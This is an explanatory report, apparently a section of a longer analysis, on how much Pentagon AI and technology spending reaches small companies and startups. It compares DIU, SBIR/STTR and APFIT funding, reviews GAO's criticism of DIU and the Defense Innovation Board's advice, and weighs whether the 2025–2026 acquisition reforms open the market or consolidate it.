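The Army's Project Gatekeeper would use AI to examine a vendor's code in an isolated environment before the software reaches the Army's network, according to DefenseScoop's *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (2026). In November 2026, the Army's acting chief information officer said the Army planned to work with OpenAI on the project (Harper, 2026, *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper*). If the project works, small companies should gain the most, because they have fewer people to spend months on security paperwork.

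### How SBIR, STTR and APFIT differ

DIU looks for technology that already exists in some commercial form. A startup with an earlier-stage idea is more likely to begin with SBIR or STTR, and one with a finished product may be able to use APFIT.

| | DIU | SBIR and STTR | APFIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for | Prototypes of commercial technology | Research and early prototypes | First production runs |
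| Open to | Companies of any size, mostly nontraditional | Small businesses; STTR also requires a research institution | Small and nontraditional companies |
| Award size | About $4.5 million on average | Phase I: up to $314,363. Phase II: up to $2,095,748 | $10 million to $50 million |
| Next step | Production without a new competition | Phase III without a new competition | Further orders from a service's budget |

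The SBIR and STTR limits come from *DARPA Small Business Programs Office* (Thabet, 2025), a presentation given before the programs' legal authority lapsed that autumn. Phase I pays for a feasibility study of up to a year, and Phase II for two to three years of research and prototyping. Agencies can set lower amounts. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, offered $250,000 for Phase I and $1.8 million for Phase II. Agencies can also exceed the Phase II limit with a waiver, and an SBIR company that can already show its idea is feasible may skip Phase I.

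Unlike Phases I and II, Phase III comes with no SBIR money. Under the programs' governing law (15 U.S.C. 638), an agency can give a Phase III contract of any size or length to the company that did the earlier research, without opening it to competitors. Despite this advantage, the company still has to find an office willing to pay, just as it would after a DIU prototype. NanoBioFAB's Phase II contract and Saltenna's Phase I contract may never lead to a Phase III.

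APFIT supplies the production money that the other programs lack. In its first round for fiscal 2026, the average project received more than $30 million and the largest received $49.7 million, just under the legal limit of $50 million, according to the War Department. The final round, announced in July 2026, included 30 awards worth $548.1 million (Defense Daily's *DoD Awards $548 Million In APFIT Funds, Including First Software Investments*). MeriTalk reported that these covered 24 projects, which works out to about $23 million per project. The smallest APFIT award is more than twice the size of the average DIU prototype award.

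A company can use the programs in sequence. Thabet reports that 11 companies received APFIT money after working for DARPA. Among them, MicroLink Devices received $18 million for satellite solar panels, and Lynntech received $10.25 million for equipment that trains aircrew to recognize breathing problems.

Both of those companies make hardware. APFIT made its first software-only awards in the July 2026 round, according to Edwards (2026). When Shyu recommended the program to her audience in Reston in March 2024, a startup that sold only AI software would therefore have had no successful example to follow.

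### DIU's results so far

Beck told Congress that DIU had made 531 prototype awards worth $2.4 billion, an average of about $4.5 million. They went to 411 companies, of which more than 91% were nontraditional, 68% were small businesses and 32% were new to Pentagon contracting. The award count appears to run through September 2024, because it equals the 450 awards GAO counted through fiscal 2023 plus the 81 from fiscal 2024.

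These percentages seem to count companies, not dollars. If one large company received $50 million and two small ones received $1 million each, small companies would make up two-thirds of the recipients but get only 4% of the money. Beck did not say how much of the $2.4 billion went to small businesses. The share of newcomers may be more impressive, since roughly 130 companies got their first Pentagon award through DIU.

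DIU also reports a "transition rate," which rose from 51% in fiscal 2023 to 56% a year later. GAO explained that for the 2023 figure, DIU counted projects with at least one completed prototype. A project can involve several companies, so the rate doesn't measure a single startup's chance of reaching production. By the end of fiscal 2023, 62 of the 450 agreements, or 14%, had led to production. That share understates a typical company's chance because many of the other prototypes were unfinished, but the chance was probably still below 51%.

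In his May 2026 testimony, West focused on newer ways of buying, especially prize contests, and did not update the award totals. DIU had helped launch a $100 million contest in 2025 for products that coordinate autonomous systems, and Congress had since made it easier for DIU to award prizes directly. He also described the Drone Dominance Program, which has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. Companies compete in four rounds, military operators judge the drones, and the Pentagon expects to buy more drones at a lower price each round. This gives a small manufacturer a much clearer idea of future demand than a single prototype award would, but it is less useful to a company that sells only software.

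DIU also cut its technology areas from seven to three in the summer of 2026, according to Bennet's *New DIU Director Owen West Leading Agency's Tech Priority Realignment* (2026). Olson's slides from August still list AI, along with autonomy and "kill chains" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), but not human systems, the area that ran Vannevar's project. The prototype work continues. On December 4, 2026, DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reported that DIU and the Space Force had selected three companies for a command-and-control project.

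### GAO's criticism and DIU's reply

GAO's main criticism in February 2025 was that DIU could not tell whether its new strategy was working. DIU's earlier strategy was to prove that it could prototype commercial technology quickly. The new one, which DIU adopted in 2023 and called DIU 3.0, had a harder aim: to get enough of that technology into use to fill the military's most critical gaps. DIU planned to set measurable goals by February 2024 but still had none that September, when officials said they were concentrating on carrying out the strategy.

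The earlier goals were also incomplete. Three of the five had no target, including the one for working with small and first-time companies. DIU counted those companies, but without a target there is no way to judge whether 68% was a success. William Russell, who led the review, was more positive about the prototypes. He told DefenseScoop (2025) that DIU had shown it could deliver commercial technology quickly, and that goals would help its leaders "better gauge progress and course correct."

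DIU agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations. In May 2025 it reported that it was setting up a working group to create targets and deadlines, which it would use in its annual assessment for fiscal 2026. GAO still listed all six as open after that update. West promised Congress in May 2026 that DIU would "measure everything," but his written testimony contained no target for production contracts or awards to small companies.

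## How much defense AI work reaches small companies after the reforms of 2025 and 2026

No official figure appears to exist for the share of Pentagon AI spending that goes to small companies. The closest estimate covers the whole federal government in the years before the reforms. It found that small companies received about 35% of the money in AI contracts, about half of it as SBIR research funding. Some of the largest AI deals since then have gone to Palantir, Google and OpenAI.

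The figures below come from the SBA's *Trump Administration Procured $273 Billion in Small Business Goods and Services* (2026), the Department of War's *Small Business Program Goals & Performance*, GovWin's *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022* (2025) and Beck's testimony about DIU.

| Measure | Period | Small companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars in all federal prime contracts | Fiscal 2025 | Nearly 28% ($179 billion) |
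| Dollars in Pentagon prime contracts | Fiscal 2025 | Above the goal of 23.17% |
| Dollars in Pentagon subcontracts | Fiscal 2020 | 33.4% ($55.1 billion) |
| Dollars in federal AI prime contracts | Fiscal 2022–2024 | About 35% ($1.97 billion) |
| Companies with DIU prototype awards | Through fiscal 2024 | 68% of companies |

The Pentagon's announcement of its 2025 results, *DoW Earns an "A" on FY25 Small Business Scorecard* (2026), gives an overall score of 100.46%. The score measures the department's performance against its small business goals, not the share of its spending that went to small businesses. Those goals have not become much more ambitious. The prime contract goal was 22% in fiscal 2017, and the subcontract goal has fallen from 34.5% to 30% since then.

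These official totals also include construction, food and maintenance, so they are a poor measure of technology work. Fiscal 2025 ended on September 30, 2025, so the totals don't reflect the effect of reforms that began that November.

GovWin, a market research service, gives the only estimate for AI. One sentence in its analysis dates the totals to fiscal 2022 and 2023, but the title and growth rates fit 2022 to 2024. About $1 billion of the small companies' $1.97 billion came through SBIR, which is closed to large companies. Excluding SBIR, small companies won about $1 billion of $4.6 billion, or 21%, which is a better guide to how they do when they compete with everyone else.

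Official announcements sometimes do not clearly distinguish small companies from nontraditional ones. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces First Round of FY 2026 APFIT Projects* credits APFIT in its headline with more than $1 billion for "small businesses," but its text gives the same sum for small businesses and nontraditional contractors together. The small companies' share could therefore be well under $1 billion.

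A small company may have sold to the Pentagon for decades, so newcomers need to be considered separately. In *Is the Military Attracting New Companies?*, Bresler, Bresler and Lipa (2026) compared new and existing vendors in federal contract records from fiscal 2015 to 2024. According to their abstract in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Book of Abstracts of the Twenty-Third Annual Acquisition Research Symposium* (2026), they found that the Pentagon "remains largely inaccessible" to companies without an established position and that most first-time vendors did not sell commercial technology. In a 2020 paper, they had concluded that the Pentagon's innovation programs mostly helped established contractors.

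Those records cover direct contracts, so the study would miss a startup that worked only as a subcontractor. DIU has a better record with newcomers, but it brought in roughly 130 over nine fiscal years, or only about 15 a year.

### Why newcomers fail to grow

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers chaired by Michael Bloomberg, examined the problem in January 2025 in *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation*. The board blamed the Pentagon's structure, its culture and a lack of money to take prototypes into production. The report uses "nontraditional" for any company new to the Pentagon market, which is not the legal definition.

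The board found that new companies still do not know where to start. They have trouble reaching the people who buy, fund and use military technology, so they can't tell what to build or how much capital to raise. The board also argued that the program executive offices, which manage most major purchases, came to discourage risk and favor existing suppliers as defense companies merged after the Cold War. Its main recommendation was to expand DIU into a "Sherpa" that would guide companies from their first contact with the department to production.

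The board used "culture" mostly to mean paperwork and approvals. Security clearances can add months or years of delay, and companies worry about giving away intellectual property. The board wanted standard proposal forms modeled on commercial ones, shared classified workspaces, and software approvals that every office would accept, so that a vendor could "comply once, sell many." It also wanted to end Pentagon audits of fixed-price contracts worth less than $2 million. That change would help small companies most, since an audit takes about as much staff time on a small contract as on a larger one.

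The board proposed that each service create an "Oasis Fund" to pay for production. The services would fill these funds from a pool of more than $15 billion in end-of-year money instead of asking for a new appropriation. This would get around the two-year budget cycle, but Congress would have to let the services spend the money on something other than its original purpose.

The board had reason to doubt that anyone would act on its eight recommendations. It counted 27 major investigations of defense buying between 1960 and 2009, and noted that nearly all of them had blamed bad incentives more than a lack of ideas.

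### What the reforms changed for a startup

Hegseth's acquisition overhaul of November 2025 addressed one of the board's complaints. It replaced program executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives," who can more freely trade off cost, speed and performance and shift money among related programs. Hegseth also told buyers to consider commercial products first and to keep at least two qualified suppliers for critical parts of a program into early production.

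A startup could gain from the second-supplier rule even if a prime contractor already has the main contract. It may also find a buyer who can move money to its product within a year, but the new executives can move only what Congress allows. At a 2026 panel summarized by the Reagan Foundation (2026), Philippone still listed the difficulty of shifting existing money to new programs as a barrier to modernization.

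Congress enacted parts of the overhaul in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. While the House and Senate were still working on separate bills, Capstone's *New Pentagon Funding Opens up Opportunities for Nontraditional Defense Contractors*, an analysis for investors, predicted that the changes would help new entrants and hurt prime contractors. The final act exempts nontraditional contractors from several accounting and cost-reporting rules. Small businesses were already exempt from the cost accounting standards, so they gain less from this than large newcomers do.

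The department also reorganized the offices that deal with startups. In August 2025 it moved its Chief Digital and AI Office under the research and engineering chief, Emil Michael, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). In January 2026 Hegseth put Michael in charge of a single group that also included DIU and DARPA, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*. In principle, a startup that outgrows one of these offices should now find it easier to move to the next.

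DIU's place in this group is already uncertain. Hegseth appointed West as its director in January, but West took leave in October to work on a project called AutoWarCom, and Travis Metz replaced him. According to a source quoted in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (Vincent, 2026), both men would report directly to Hegseth, which seems to bypass Michael.

The January AI strategy could help startups that lack military data. Hegseth gave the services 30 days to submit catalogs of their data and called data hoarding "a national security risk," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A startup could at least use a catalog to find out what data exists, but it would still need permission, and often a clearance, to use it. The same push makes it harder for some AI companies to compete. Pentagon staff can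 already use a version of Google's Gemini through a department website, so a startup selling a general-purpose assistant has to beat a tool its customers already have.

In July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program, which was due to begin on November 10 and would have required many more contractors to pay for outside assessments. Companies must still assess themselves. The suspension saves startups money for now, but the department is reviewing the whole program and could bring the requirement back.

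The Republican chairs of two House committees proposed in November 2026 to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work, The Record reported. The ban could affect startups that build on cheap Chinese models.

The latest change is mostly a new name. On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the official announcement. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." Existing solicitations and partnerships continue, and companies now find them at SI.mil.

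The office's new website names only two of its leaders. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespersons would not say who now runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for commanders. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI startup, said this "isn't a minor detail." A company that wants to sell to Maven needs to know whom to call, and the Defense Innovation Board described the same problem almost two years earlier.

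### The gap in SBIR and STTR

The Pentagon's main source of research money for small companies shut down while the department was reorganizing. Congress let the authority for SBIR and STTR expire on September 30, 2025, and agencies stopped making new awards, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The programs resumed when Trump signed a new law on April 13, 2026. A startup that spends $400,000 a month would have spent about $2.6 million during the gap, more than the normal limit for a Phase II award.

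Michael said the department had solicitations with more than 90 topics ready when Trump signed the law. He said it had invested over $41 billion through the programs, in 80,000 awards to 14,000 companies, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Reauthorizations accelerate tech for War Department*. That averages about $500,000 per award and nearly six awards per company. Repeat awards can be a good sign, since a successful project should move from Phase I to Phase II, but the Defense Innovation Board complained of "SBIR mills," companies that live on research awards and seldom sell a product.

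The new law runs through September 30, 2031. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) describes several changes that matter to startups:

- From fiscal 2027, agencies must limit how many proposals one company can submit. This should help newcomers, who send in fewer than the mills do.
- Agencies must check applicants for foreign security risks and reject some of them, including companies with certain links to Chinese military firms. They must also tell a rejected company the basis for the decision.
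- The Small Business Administration must train contracting officers to make Phase III awards, which the board had also recommended for the Pentagon.
- Large agencies can make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million to companies that have already had a Phase II award.

The last of these is meant to help companies cross the valley of death, but few small companies will qualify. A company must match the award dollar for dollar with new private investment or other federal money. For Pentagon awards, a senior buying official must also commit to including the technology in the department's multiyear budget plan. A startup that meets both conditions already has much of the funding and Pentagon support it needs to cross.

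The money may also be very limited. The Congressional Research Service puts the cap on these awards at 0.5% of an agency's SBIR funds. All agencies together awarded $4.4 billion through SBIR in fiscal 2022, and 0.5% of that is $22 million, less than one award at the $30 million maximum. Unless the cap applies to a larger budget than that description suggests, the awards will be rare or much smaller than the maximum.

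### Whether the market is opening or consolidating

Supporters of faster commercial buying think it gives new companies a fairer chance. Michael told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would remove "some of the barriers" small businesses face. Experts cited in *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) see the Drone Dominance competition as part of a wider change in how the department develops startups. After the second round, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winning vendors, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Orders on that scale are much better evidence of a fairer chance than a promise to remove barriers, at least for companies that make hardware.

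Investors expect newcomers to win more work. Venture capital firms put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Headlines*, a newsletter on defense buying. That is almost half of what the Pentagon has invested through SBIR and STTR since the programs began. The money went into 262 deals averaging about $76 million each, so a few very large ones probably took much of it. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, recently doubled in value to $61 billion, according to the newsletter. Shield AI was worth $12.5 billion and Saronic $9.25 billion.

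Critics such as Nicholas Hooper argue that the reforms are producing a new set of dominant companies, and the biggest AI contracts fit this view. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reports that the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The next month the Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion, about five times the total GovWin counted in federal AI contracts for all small companies over three years. But the Army may spend less than $10 billion, and may take as long as ten years to spend it, so the gap between Palantir and small companies is smaller than these totals suggest.

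The Palantir agreement also shows how commercial buying can favor large companies. It combined 75 awards into one, gave the Army and other Pentagon offices volume discounts and removed resellers' fees, according to ExecutiveGov. This is a sensible way to buy software that many offices already use, but an office that wants a startup's product must now justify a separate purchase when it could order from Palantir at a discount.

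Palantir also built Maven, which Pentagon leaders have ordered the department to make a formal program of record. That would give Maven a secure place in the budget, which Plumb said the 20 vendors behind the military's command network lacked. Smaller companies may be able to supply parts of Maven, but they would depend on a much larger company's platform.

The Defense Innovation Board opened its report with a quotation from Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, and cited his essay on defense reform. Much of the board's advice would help small companies, but its use of Sankar's work suggests that reformers listen more to large newcomers such as Palantir than to a startup with 20 employees.

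On current evidence, Hooper is probably right about where the largest AI contracts are going. The supporters can fairly reply that Anduril and Saronic were startups within the past decade, so the market was open enough for some companies to grow very large. Neither point shows whether small companies' share of AI spending has risen or fallen since the reforms. The SBA released its fiscal 2025 results in June 2026, so the first official contract figures from after the overhaul will probably appear in mid-2027. Those figures may not separate AI from other work.
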